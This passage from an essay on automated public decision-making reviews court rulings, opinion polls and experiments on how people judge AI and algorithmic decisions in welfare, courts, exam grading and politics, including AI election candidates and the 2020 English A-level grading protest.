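None of these courts required the government to go back to human decisions. *Bauserman*, the Michigan case, also depended on due process. Courts have mostly objected to missing legal authority, reasons or review, and they would object to the same defects in a clerk's work. This protection is limited because a government can often correct the defect and keep the policy, as Arkansas did.

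Some law does restrict automation as such. Article 22 sets a default prohibition, though legislatures can make exceptions. France's Constitutional Council went further in 2018 and ruled that a public body may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation. The Council was still concerned with reasons, because officials who cannot follow how a program changes cannot explain its decisions. Albania's Constitutional Court set a different limit, holding that a tool cannot take over public powers.

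*Pintarich* fits the pattern least well. The majority held that a decision requires a human mental process, and the citizen who had relied on the computer's letter lost. This requirement protects the public only if the government must also stand by what its computers send out.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* is an exception of another kind, because the judge examined both whether the formula worked and whether the state had followed the right procedure. Such challenges require evidence that few claimants can obtain alone. The Idaho claimants succeeded after they obtained the formula and the facts about its data, but the defendant in *Loomis* could not obtain such information.

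## Opinion polls, votes and protests

Few people who receive an automated decision challenge it in court. Opinion polls cover more of the public, and elections and protests show how people act when they have something to gain or lose.

### An algorithm in parliament

In January 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States. They asked how people would feel about cutting the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) reports that 51% of Europeans were in favour, though only 16% strongly. Support ranged from 66% in Spain to 31% in the UK. In China it was 75%, while 60% of Americans were against.

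The headlines *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (Protothema, 2021) and *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* (IE University) suggest that respondents wanted to replace all MPs, but the survey question was about replacing only some of them.

The wording also made the idea attractive. The question described an algorithm that would maximise the respondent's interests, but did not explain how it would settle conflicts between different people's interests, as a parliament must. The published answers did not include "I don't know" either. When the same survey offered that answer to a question about siding with the US or China, 41% of Europeans chose it, so some of the 51% may have had no settled view.

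The national figures are even less certain. If the sample was spread evenly, each country had about 250 respondents, and chance could shift a result by about six points either way. The 54% opposed in Germany is therefore weak evidence that most Germans were opposed.

In an earlier survey, from 2019, a quarter of Europeans said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country (IE University, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*). Support did not necessarily double in two years, because letting AI make national decisions is a bigger step than giving it some parliamentary seats.

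The people surveyed in 2021 were much more cautious about decisions about their own lives. Although IE University told them that AI is often more accurate than humans, only 30% of Europeans preferred AI to a human for deciding their welfare payments, and 25% for granting their mortgage. Even fewer chose it for bail or a medical diagnosis. In the university's 2024 survey, 79% of Europeans supported AI in public services such as managing traffic, but 64% opposed it in parole decisions.

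### Better than elected representatives?

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs international online surveys called Global Dialogues. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that nearly 38% of participants in the fourth round thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. That round surveyed about 1,050 people from 68 countries in May 2025. In the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants from 69 countries, the figure was 36.6%.

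The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says agreement rose slightly in each round between March and August 2025, but the ninth round shows no sign that the rise continued. The organisation's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, gives a much higher figure, 58%, for a comparison with local elected representatives. A 20-point gap between samples of this size is too large to be due to chance. The review does not state the survey round or the exact question, so the lower figures are safer to use.

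People can think AI would decide better than politicians without wanting it to decide. The ninth round also asked people how they would most like their community's decisions to be handled. Only 3.7% chose an AI that would decide on their behalf, while 49.7% chose an AI that would help them understand the issues so that they could decide for themselves. Another 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, so respondents were rejecting delegation in general more than AI in particular, and many would also be dissatisfied with an ordinary town council because it decides on residents' behalf.

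The project then asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than people. Even then, 70.6% thought it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% thought it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One widely supported explanation was that people are affected by these decisions and an AI is not. This does not quite justify preferring human judges, since a judge who sends a stranger to prison is not affected by the sentence either.

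Participants were more comfortable with AI handling routine matters. A third would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than attend a longer meeting in person. For everyday administrative decisions, 45.4% preferred help from an AI and 27.2% from a person.

These figures do not measure world opinion. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that its survey is not a nationally representative poll. It recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 67% of them were under 35. People who use such a website are probably more comfortable with computers than the general public. But the 36.6% and the 3.7% both come from the same participants, so a difference between samples cannot explain that gap.

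### Deciding who gets welfare in Britain

The best poll on a specific government use comes from the UK. Between October 25 and November 24, 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people, drawn from a panel that had been recruited at random. They asked about eight uses of AI, including checks on whether someone is eligible for benefits such as Universal Credit. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports the answers:

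| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Thought it beneficial | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing welfare eligibility | 18% | 47% | 59% |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |

The institutes asked about benefits and concerns separately, so people could report both. 52% thought AI would make welfare decisions faster and easier, but 60% worried that staff would rely on the technology too much, and 60% worried that it would fail to account for individual differences.

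In the previous survey, in 2022–23, 44% were concerned about AI in welfare. The two surveys sampled different people, and the earlier one excluded Northern Ireland, so the institutes treat the rise as an indication, not proof, of a trend.

The survey is also relevant to the argument that governments owe people explanations. Respondents were told that AI may be faster and more accurate than a person but that nobody may be able to explain its decisions. Only 8% put accuracy ahead of explanation, while 62% wanted an explanation with every decision, including 37% who wanted humans to make every decision. Respondents seemed to care less about explanations in medicine, where 41% worried about the transparency of AI that reads cancer scans, compared with 54% for AI that assesses benefit claims. This fits Lazar's view that patients have better reasons than benefit claimants to trust a decision they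 cannot understand.

National averages can hide objections from the people a system affects most. Overall, 63% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 68% of those on low incomes, who are more likely to need benefits. Among Black respondents, 71% were concerned about AI in welfare, though only 198 were surveyed.

Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found that people with authoritarian views were more positive about AI deciding welfare eligibility than people with libertarian views. People who want the state to police claims strictly may welcome a system that libertarians see as surveillance.

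Other British polls had similar findings. Ipsos' *Navigating the AI Transition* reports that people were uncomfortable with AI assessing benefits or marking exams without human oversight, but open to specific uses that help staff. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) describes a survey of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta. In that survey, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector at all.

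### Polls from 2026

In a much larger survey of 30,698 people, conducted between November 2025 and March 2026, the UK government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) found that 77% were comfortable with the government using the data it collects to make better decisions and deliver services. This does not necessarily contradict the preceding evidence, because the question asked about data without mentioning AI and described the decisions as better. Someone could agree with it while opposing any automated refusal of benefits. In the same survey, 74% worried that information from AI might be inaccurate.

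In the United States, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2 how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions and to make unbiased decisions. For ethical decisions, 23% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, and 64% not much or not at all. Trust in AI to make unbiased decisions was somewhat higher, at 32%. The questions were about AI in general and did not compare it with any alternative, so respondents who distrust AI could still prefer it to a particular official.

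Familiarity with AI has not removed this caution. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. They were still far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves. A person can ignore a chatbot's suggestion, but not a decision to refuse their claim.

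### Why distrust can push opinion either way

Much of the variation comes from what respondents are asked to picture. They can imagine an algorithm in parliament however they like, but a decision about their own benefits makes them think of what they could lose. People also accept advice more readily than binding decisions, as the gap between 49.7% and 3.7% illustrates.

Dislike of politicians probably adds to support for AI in parliament. When IE University asked Europeans what would most improve their belief in democracy, their top choice was ending corruption. People who expect members of parliament to take bribes have reason to like the idea of an AI member that cannot be bribed. Their support might shrink if the current members behaved better.

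Albania would be a good place to test this, because its government gave the chatbot Diella a minister's title as a remedy for corruption, but there appears to be no published poll of Albanians about it. Distrust was already common before the appointment. In 2023, 81.5% of Albanians surveyed regarded high-level corruption as widespread, and 59% thought the central government lacked transparency, according to UNDP's *Presentation of “Trust in Governance 2023” Opinion Poll Findings*.

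Such distrust might lead people to welcome a digital minister, or to dismiss one because the same government runs it. Social Europe's *Albania's AI Minister Cannot Fix What Citizens No Longer Trust* argues that many Albanians see the appointment as an empty gesture. That is a commentator's judgement, but it suggests that pollsters should ask whether people distrust the person making a decision or the institution behind it, since software that replaces the person usually still belongs to the institution.

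### AI on the ballot

A handful of people have campaigned for office by promising to let an AI system guide their decisions or decide for them, but they won few votes.

| Election | Result | Who would legally have held the office |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, Japan, April 2018 | 4,013 votes (about 9%), third place | Michihito Matsuda |
| Danish parliament, November 2022 | The Synthetic Party did not reach the ballot | The party's human candidates |
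| UK Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, July 2024 | 179 votes (0.3%) | Steve Endacott |
| Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, primary, August 2024 | 327 votes (about 3%) | Victor Miller |
| Indigenous seats in Colombia's Congress, March 2026 | Under 3,000 votes (less than 2%) | Carlos Redondo Rincón or Luz Rincón |

In every case a human would have taken office. Matsuda's posters showed a robot, but Matsuda was the candidate. Endacott, a businessman, ran as "AI Steve" and promised to follow policies that local people had developed with his chatbot. Miller promised that a chatbot called VIC would make the decisions and he would carry them out. Voters could not have legally enforced either promise.

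Miller's campaign also showed how much an AI politician can depend on a company. OpenAI cut off his access to the chatbot during the campaign because he had broken its rules on political use. If he had won and OpenAI had cut off access after the election, a private company would have removed the decision-maker that voters thought they had chosen.

The Synthetic Party, founded by a Danish artists' collective, had a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead. It needed about 20,000 signatures to stand in the 2022 election and had 11 a few weeks beforehand. The party reached an international audience as a work of art, but Danes never had the chance to vote for or against it.

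Colombia's Gaitana IA would have had an advisory role, a more modest one than its publicity suggested. Latin America Reports' *‘Gaitana IA’* (2026) explains that young members of the Indigenous Senú community designed it to organise proposals from the public, and modelled it on the way their community reaches agreement around a table. At least 100 people would have to approve a decision, and the human members of Congress would then take it forward. Its co-founder, Natalia Aase, distinguished it from a chatbot that generates its own answers.

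Latin America Reports takes the result as a sign that many people remain sceptical of the approach. They may be, but little-known candidates without a large party behind them usually lose whether or not they use AI. In Brighton, voting for AI Steve also meant giving up a say in the contest between the main parties. Other voters may have picked an AI candidate as a joke or to protest against politicians, so the 9% result in Tama does not mean that 9% of its residents wanted a robot mayor. Five campaigns that attracted attention because they were odd cannot show how many people would accept an AI representative.

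These candidacies still give a reason to doubt that the 51% in the 2021 poll would turn into votes. The Japanese party Team Mirai has done better with something closer to what the Global Dialogues participants preferred. Its founder, the engineer Takahiro Anno, used AI to collect and sort voters' ideas without presenting it as the candidate, and won a seat in the upper house in July 2025. Anno is an unusually capable campaigner, so the technology may have contributed little to his success.

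### England's exam grades

The largest protest against an official algorithm took place in England in August 2020. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, and 18-year-olds needed A-level grades to get into university. Ofqual, the exams regulator, worked them out as follows:

1. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest.
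2. Ofqual looked at the grades the school's students had achieved in that subject over the previous three years. It adjusted them if this year's group had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous groups had.
3. It gave the resulting set of grades to this year's students in rank order.

Suppose a school's past chemistry results, after any adjustment, imply 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds for a class of 20. In a class this size, the students' ranking determines who gets which grade, and the teacher's estimates do not count. The top two students get As. Even if the best student was on course for an A*, the highest grade, she cannot get one because the school's past results do not imply any. The student ranked ninth gets a C even if his teacher expected a B.

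Small classes gave too little data for this, so Ofqual used the teachers' estimates for groups of five or fewer and gave them some weight in groups of up to 15. Teachers tend to be generous, so students in small classes gained. Private schools have more small classes than state schools, and the share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with about 2 points at state comprehensives.

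Students received their grades on August 13. About 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, most of them by one grade. Students who had lost university places gathered outside the education department in London and chanted obscenities about the algorithm. On August 17, the government and Ofqual reversed the policy and gave students the higher of their teacher's estimate and the calculated grade. Scotland had done the same with a similar policy the week before.

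The formula did what its designers intended, and it was not a learned model. Ministers had told Ofqual to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years, which meant marking many students down if teachers were optimistic. Prime Minister Boris Johnson nevertheless blamed a "mutant algorithm". The head of Ofqual resigned, and the education department's most senior official lost his job. But the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed in office for another year.

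In the spring, Ofqual had consulted the public on its plans and received more than 12,000 responses, most of which supported its main proposals. But respondents did not yet know whose grades would fall, which made it easy to support keeping standards consistent. Once the results were out, each student could compare the formula's grade with their teacher's. The consultation would have tested support better if it had shown people sample results, including some for students whose grades would fall.

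The students' main complaint, like Eric Loomis's about his risk score, was that the system judged them by how other people had behaved. But the protest does not show that they would have accepted the same grades from a person. They demanded their teachers' estimates instead, which they could have preferred either because people made them or because they were more generous. After the reversal, 38% of A-level grades were A or A*, compared with 25% in 2019.

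The size of a protest also does not measure the harm. Hundreds of thousands of students opened their results on the same morning, with journalists watching, and could see at once that others had the same problem. Robodebt's letters went out over several years to people who did not know one another, many of whom assumed they had made a mistake. The #NotMyDebt campaign began collecting their stories around the start of 2017, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019. Welfare recipients' objections also did not stop Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot.

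### Trust after the scandals

A government's treatment of wrongly accused claimants could discourage others from claiming what they are owed. Some Robodebt victims told the royal commission that they had lost trust in government, and parents caught up in the Dutch scandal have good reason to be wary of any allowance they may later have to repay. But no published study appears to have isolated the effect of either scandal on how many eligible people claim.

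National trends cannot show whether the two scandals affected public trust. Robodebt ended a few months before the pandemic, when Australia temporarily raised benefits and far more people claimed them. The Dutch scandal peaked during a lockdown, so a change in trust that year could have several causes. The Dutch prime minister won an election soon afterwards, which suggests that the scandal did not decide most people's votes, though people can vote for a party and still be afraid of the tax office.

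Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing people who received a wrongful debt with similar people who did not. If those with the debt later claimed benefits less often when they became unemployed or had a child, lost trust would be a likely reason. Such a study would need benefit records linked over many years, and would have to account for people who could not claim because they had already lost their home or their health because of the debt.

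### Whether silence is consent

Most automated decisions provoke no protest. In the DSIT survey, 82% of people who had used the UK government's digital services reported a positive experience. These findings do not necessarily mean that the public has accepted automation in practice, whatever people tell pollsters.

But people cannot consent to something they have never heard of. Only 18% of those surveyed by the Ada Lovelace Institute knew that AI could be used to assess eligibility for benefits. A driver who renews a licence online without complaint has accepted a convenient website, which may or may not involve an automated decision. We cannot infer from this that she accepts the use of fraud scores for welfare claimants.

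Even people who do know may have no real choice. The philosopher David Hume made this objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared a poor person who cannot afford to leave to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can escape only by jumping into the sea. Similarly, someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent will fill in the form whatever system the agency uses to read it.

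Silence is better evidence of acceptance when people know about the system and can easily refuse it. If a tax office sends people a calculation, explains that a computer made it and offers a quick check by an official, few requests would suggest that most people are content. It could also mean that they did not understand the letter, so the office would need to ask a sample of them. If 2% do ask for an official, the office would not be justified in refusing them just because the other 98% are content.

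## Experiments on how people judge decisions made by AI

Polls can show that people dislike the idea of AI deciding benefit claims, but not why. They might want a person involved, expect the AI to make mistakes, or object to any refusal, whoever makes it. Experiments can help separate these reasons.

### Two ways to run the experiment

In a vignette experiment, participants rate a decision described in a short story. Researchers randomly assign each participant a version of the story, varying details such as whether a person or a program made the decision. Because of this random assignment, a clear difference in ratings between versions probably comes from the detail that changed.

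A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Participants choose repeatedly between two options with randomly assigned features. For example, one system for issuing permits might be 95% accurate, cost £20 per application and have an official check every case, while the other is 85% accurate, costs £5 and has no official check. If people choose systems with an official check 55% of the time and systems without one 45% of the time, the check raises a system's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points on average.

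Conjoint results depend on the options the researchers offer. Accuracy will look more important if they compare 95% with 60% than if they compare 95% with 90%. And someone who has to choose between two AI systems may dislike both.

### Why a fair procedure might matter

Much of this research builds on the psychologist Tom Tyler's work on procedural justice. Tyler argued that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair, and that they accept an unwelcome decision more readily if the authority heard them out and treated them neutrally. A driver, for example, may resent a fine less if the judge listened to her explanation and gave reasons that would apply to anyone.

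Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, distinguish two reasons why people value a hearing. Speaking might change the result, and being given the chance to speak shows that the authority regards them as members of the community whose views count. People can therefore value a hearing that has little influence on the decision, as long as they don't think it is a sham. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, participants who could give their opinion only after the experimenter had decided still rated the process as fairer than participants who never got to speak did.

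This may not apply to machines. A hearing before a computer may seem pointless if the computer cannot understand what people tell it.

### Politicians, AI or both

In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 members of a German volunteer survey panel about the European Union's annual budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending. Participants read either that politicians had decided the budget, that an AI system had, or that politicians had passed a budget the AI suggested. They then answered questions about input, throughput and output legitimacy on scales from 1 to 5. The table compares the two AI versions with politicians deciding on their own:

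| What participants rated | AI decides | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part (input) | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Fairness of the process (throughput) | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |
| Likelihood of reaching the EU's goals (output) | 0.22 lower | No clear difference |
| Acceptance of the budget (output) | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, says the experiment found that people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate. "Less legitimate" would be more accurate, since participants rated the AI's chance of reaching the EU's goals at 3.15, slightly above the middle of the scale.

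Participants gave politicians only 1.90 out of 5 for letting citizens take part, so feeling well represented does not explain why they preferred politicians. They expected to have even less say under an AI. This was reasonable, because the text they read described an AI that would use all available data to reach an optimal result but did not mention who would define "optimal".

### Human and AI judges

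Chen and colleagues studied decisions about one person. In September 2020 they showed 1,710 Americans a story about John Smith, aged 25, who loses his case in every version. An arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera, a court denies him bail on a drugs charge, or a court gives him the maximum 15 years for manslaughter. The researchers varied three other details at random:

- **The decision-maker.** This was either an experienced human or an algorithm. In the bail story, for example, both could predict risk "to a very high degree of accuracy".
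- **The hearing.** John either presented his case in person or had no chance to. With an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.
- **The reasoning.** It either followed a flowchart that anyone could check, or was too complex to describe in simple terms.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The researchers then repeated the experiment in March 2021 with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

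| Change to the story | Effect in 2020 | Effect in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable reasoning instead of complex | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing before an algorithm raised participants' ratings by about as much as a hearing before a human did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the hearing and the understandable reasoning together raised perceived fairness by about 0.58 points, as much as using an algorithm lowered it. An AI judge that offered both would therefore seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither, and about half a point less fair than a human judge who offered both. Chen and colleagues call their proposed remedy "algorithmic offsetting". It makes most sense where courts cannot afford to hear people now, as in some small claims, and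 offers little in serious criminal cases, where defendants already get a hearing.

Other beliefs about the judge were also estimated to explain part of the gap in the second experiment. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about how well the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about John's chance to voice his arguments for only 2%. So doubts about whether an algorithm decides cases correctly seem to matter more to people than being heard by a person, even after they read that the algorithm is highly accurate.

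If that is correct, good public evidence of accuracy could shrink the gap. However, the researchers randomly assigned the type of judge, not participants' beliefs. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI judge may rate it low on everything, and better accuracy figures might not change their mind.

*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with a total of 1,822 participants. Participants imagined that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce, so the case had no losing side. They read that either an experienced local judge or a fully automated system would handle the case. They rated how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable that judge or system was, and how likely they would be to take the case to court.

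In the second experiment, trust in the algorithm was 0.53 standard deviations lower than trust in the human judge, and willingness to go to court was 1.04 standard deviations lower with the algorithm. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 70% of people with the human judge reported more trust, and about 85% more willingness to go to court, than the average person with the algorithm. Participants recognised that the algorithm would be faster and cheaper. They trusted it least when the story included emotional complications, such as a spouse's mental health problems.

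The larger effect on willingness to go to court suggests that people may avoid an automated court for reasons other than distrust, such as not wanting to be the first to use one.

### Adding a person

Participants in the EU experiment mostly stopped objecting once politicians had the final decision, and later experiments on courts found something similar. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants in total. When a human judge reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, participants rated the procedure just as fair as one with a human judge alone. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a much smaller experiment with 264 people.

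The thoroughness of the human review hardly mattered. According to Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the 2026 paper, the researchers told some participants that the judge had reviewed the case thoroughly and others that the review was brief. Even a brief review closed the fairness gap completely. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check leads people to accept a bad algorithm.

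Participants may have assumed that a judge could spot an obvious mistake in a moment, so they weren't necessarily naive. But an official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may miss even obvious mistakes, and a short story about one case doesn't show this.

Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) ran three British studies for *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence*. People wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or experts, and preferred it to advise them rather than decide by itself. These results don't show that people want AI excluded from public decisions.

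In *Citizens’ acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) ran a conjoint experiment on AI systems that process immigration visas and parking permits, with hypotheses and methods published in advance. More human involvement made people more willing to accept a system, but the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports that cost and accuracy mattered more.

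That ranking depends on the costs and accuracy levels the researchers chose, but it suggests that an agency cannot expect human sign-off to make up for an expensive or unreliable system. Most vignettes leave accuracy and cost vague, which may lead participants to give the human's role more weight than they would if they had the figures.

### Source code or an explanation

Courts have given some people a system's code and others an explanation, as in the Spanish and Austrian cases. Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* compares how access to code and an explanation affect trust, using two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Officials have little discretion in the first and much more in the second.

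An explanation raised trust more than access to the algorithm did, though the effects differed between the two scenarios. This makes sense, because most people cannot read code but can judge whether a reason applies to them. When Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025, an explanation again raised trust, but so did access. Perhaps some people take openness as a sign that an agency has nothing to hide, even if they never look at the code.

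If openness works as a signal, an explanation may too, whatever it contains. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Its second experiment, with 1,005 people, included explanations that told people what to do to get the result they wanted. The researchers concluded that an explanation "in any form" increased trust in the police's algorithmic recommendations. They suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself.

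An agency can therefore win trust with a short letter, without publishing thousands of lines of code. But if any explanation increases trust, a vague one may do so as well as one that reveals the decisive mistake. The moral arguments for explaining decisions depend on what people can learn from the explanation, so an increase in trust does not show that an agency has met its duty to explain.

### When people prefer the algorithm

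Not every experiment finds that people resist algorithms. *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2018) tested whether people trust algorithms to forecast political events and to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. Participants trusted algorithms more than other sources of advice, even when the researchers told them that humans were just as good at the task. In a conjoint experiment on which algorithms people prefer, several features that worry scholars mattered little to the public.

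This does not contradict the experiments on judges, because participants were using advice they could ignore, while John Smith had no choice. The finding about scholars' concerns shows only what survey participants care about. A flaw in a sentencing tool can harm a defendant even if they don't care about it.

People may also welcome an algorithm when they distrust the person it would replace. The participants Horvath and colleagues studied worried about human bias as well as unfair AI. For parking permits, they preferred less human input when the official would have had a lot of discretion. An applicant who suspects that an official favours friends might well prefer a fixed rule.

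Race may matter for the same reason. In the version of the experiment that the Tinbergen Institute describes, Black participants also rated AI courts as less fair than human ones, but by a significantly smaller margin than white participants did. In the 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues, human review fully closed the gap for white and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. This may be because a judge's review reassures people who trust judges more than it reassures people with reason to doubt them. The comparison cannot prove this, because researchers can't randomly assign a participant's race or politics.

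Experimental economists have studied rule-breaking in games where players can pay into a shared pot or take advantage of those who do. Players who had seriously broken the rules preferred to be punished by an algorithm rather than a human when they did not know how severe the punishment would be. They rated human and automated punishments as similarly fair, except that they thought a human who chose a lighter penalty was fairer. So people may value human discretion mainly when they expect leniency.

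### Losing, high stakes and the purpose of a decision

A benefit claimant might reject a computer's decision simply because she lost. Most of the experiments on AI provide little evidence about this because they hold the outcome constant. For example, John Smith always loses, and the EU budget is always the same. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the decision-maker, but it doesn't allow a comparison with the effect of winning.

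In a large set of experiments on government decisions that didn't involve AI, the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that getting the result one wanted was by far the strongest influence on whether people accepted a decision. Fair procedures helped, but much less. If the same is true of AI, a claimant would usually prefer a computer that approves her claim to a sympathetic officer who rejects it.

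The evidence on the effect of stakes is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, using an algorithm lowered ratings by 0.35 points in the camera dispute, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence. The differences between these figures could be due to chance. The three stories also differ in more than the stakes, since sentencing involves a moral judgement, unlike deciding a dispute about a smudged camera lens.

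The purpose of a decision may matter more than its size. In survey experiments with a national US sample, Raviv's *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* (2025) found that people accepted algorithms more readily for decisions meant to assist someone than for decisions meant to sanction. Haesevoets and colleagues found that acceptance was higher when a decision was less ideologically charged. Under either finding, people would presumably object little to AI sorting parking applications and much more to AI cutting benefits to punish cheating.

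### Experiments since chatbots became common

Several of the best-known experiments took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Participants had probably never talked to a computer that could give a fluent answer, and some may have pictured a robot or a spreadsheet. People who use a chatbot every day might trust AI more, or might trust it less because they have seen it make things up.

The two experiments published in 2026 on human, AI and hybrid judges found the same preference for a human in charge as the experiments of 2019 to 2021. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reached a similar conclusion in 2025, though it compared studies without pooling their data in a meta-analysis.

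*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a preregistered UK experiment on tax, welfare and bail. Participants who read about AI that made a public service more efficient trusted the government more than those who read about a service run by humans, but felt they had less control. A single question about support for AI would not capture both effects, because someone can like getting a faster tax refund and still feel they have less control over how the tax office treats them.

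Other participants read about one of three risks: that officials could not assess how the AI decided, that the government could no longer manage without it, or that people had no clear way to challenge it. Their trust and sense of control both fell sharply. The researchers use the term "failure by success" for the general pattern in which early gains encourage governments to rely on AI and the public notices the loss of control later.

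The fall in trust does not show that AI was the problem, since people would presumably also distrust a human office whose decisions nobody could challenge. The result does suggest that support based on efficiency may not last once people learn how a system works. However, the experiment compared different people at one moment rather than following the same people over time.

Some evidence also suggests that opinions can move the other way. In *Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2023) warned that relying solely on algorithms might damage trust. But they also found that people who read about a successful use of an algorithm tended to trust that decision more, which in turn tended to increase their support for police algorithms in general.

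Most of these experiments ask people about an algorithm or AI system in a story. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) had 181 participants interact with an AI system. An AI interviewer asked about their experiences with a policy issue, and an interactive display then showed them other people's experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. All of them encountered a decision that went against their stated preferences. Using the display made them rate the decision as more legitimate and understand others' views better.

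The result suggests that AI can help people feel that their experiences have counted, which Tyler thought important. It does not show that people would accept a chatbot as a judge, because the AI in this case helped people talk to one another and did not replace an official.

### Survey answers and real behaviour

Survey participants skim some details that a real defendant would care about a great deal. In Chen and colleagues' two experiments, between 19% and 24% of participants could not correctly recall whether John, the fictional defendant, had received a hearing. Their inattention probably caused the experiments to understate the importance of the hearing.

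The participants also came mostly from a few rich countries, especially the US, the UK, Germany and the Netherlands. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, which reviews some of this research, cautions against applying such findings to other times, places and contexts. In *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues recruited a broader sample of 1,921 people from 20 countries, but this averages only 96 per country.

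Even within rich countries, the samples differ from the people automated decisions affect most. In the EU budget experiment, for example, about 59% of participants had a university-level education. The participants were unpaid survey volunteers, and probably few of them were waiting for an overdue benefit payment.

The most important limitation is that nearly all of these experiments measure attitudes. Tyler's theory predicts that people who see an authority as fair will comply with it, but a rating of 5 out of 7 does not show that anyone paid a debt or obeyed an order. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues did measure behaviour related to trust. People can also comply with a decision they consider illegitimate because they fear the penalty.

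### Acceptance without better decisions

An agency could use these results as a guide to making any system acceptable without necessarily making its decisions more accurate. It could add a person who looks briefly at each case, write a friendly explanation and describe how efficient the system is.

The experiments suggest that people can become more accepting of decisions even when the decisions are no better. Participants rated a procedure as fairer when the person affected got a hearing, even though he received the same unfavorable decision either way. A brief human review reassured participants as much as a thorough one.

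Because the researchers fixed the decisions in advance, their experiments cannot show whether explanations and human review would improve decisions in practice. A letter that names the decisive fact might lead a claimant to correct it if it is wrong. A reviewer with enough time might catch an error, although field evidence from bail hearings suggests that officials often overrule a tool in the wrong cases.

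An agency could test this by adding explanations to a random half of its refusal letters and having independent experts reassess a sample of all refusals. Suppose there are 1,000 refusals in each half, of which 200 are wrong, and that without an explanation 20% of people appeal whether or not the refusal was right. The results might look like this:

| Letter | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | Total appeals |
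|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Useful explanation | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Merely reassuring explanation | 20 | 80 | 100 |

An agency that counted only appeals would choose the reassuring letter, because it halves them. But that letter also halves the number of wrongly refused people who appeal, while the useful letter triples that number without changing the total number of appeals. The reassuring letter might also score higher in a survey, since it would leave more people content with their refusal.
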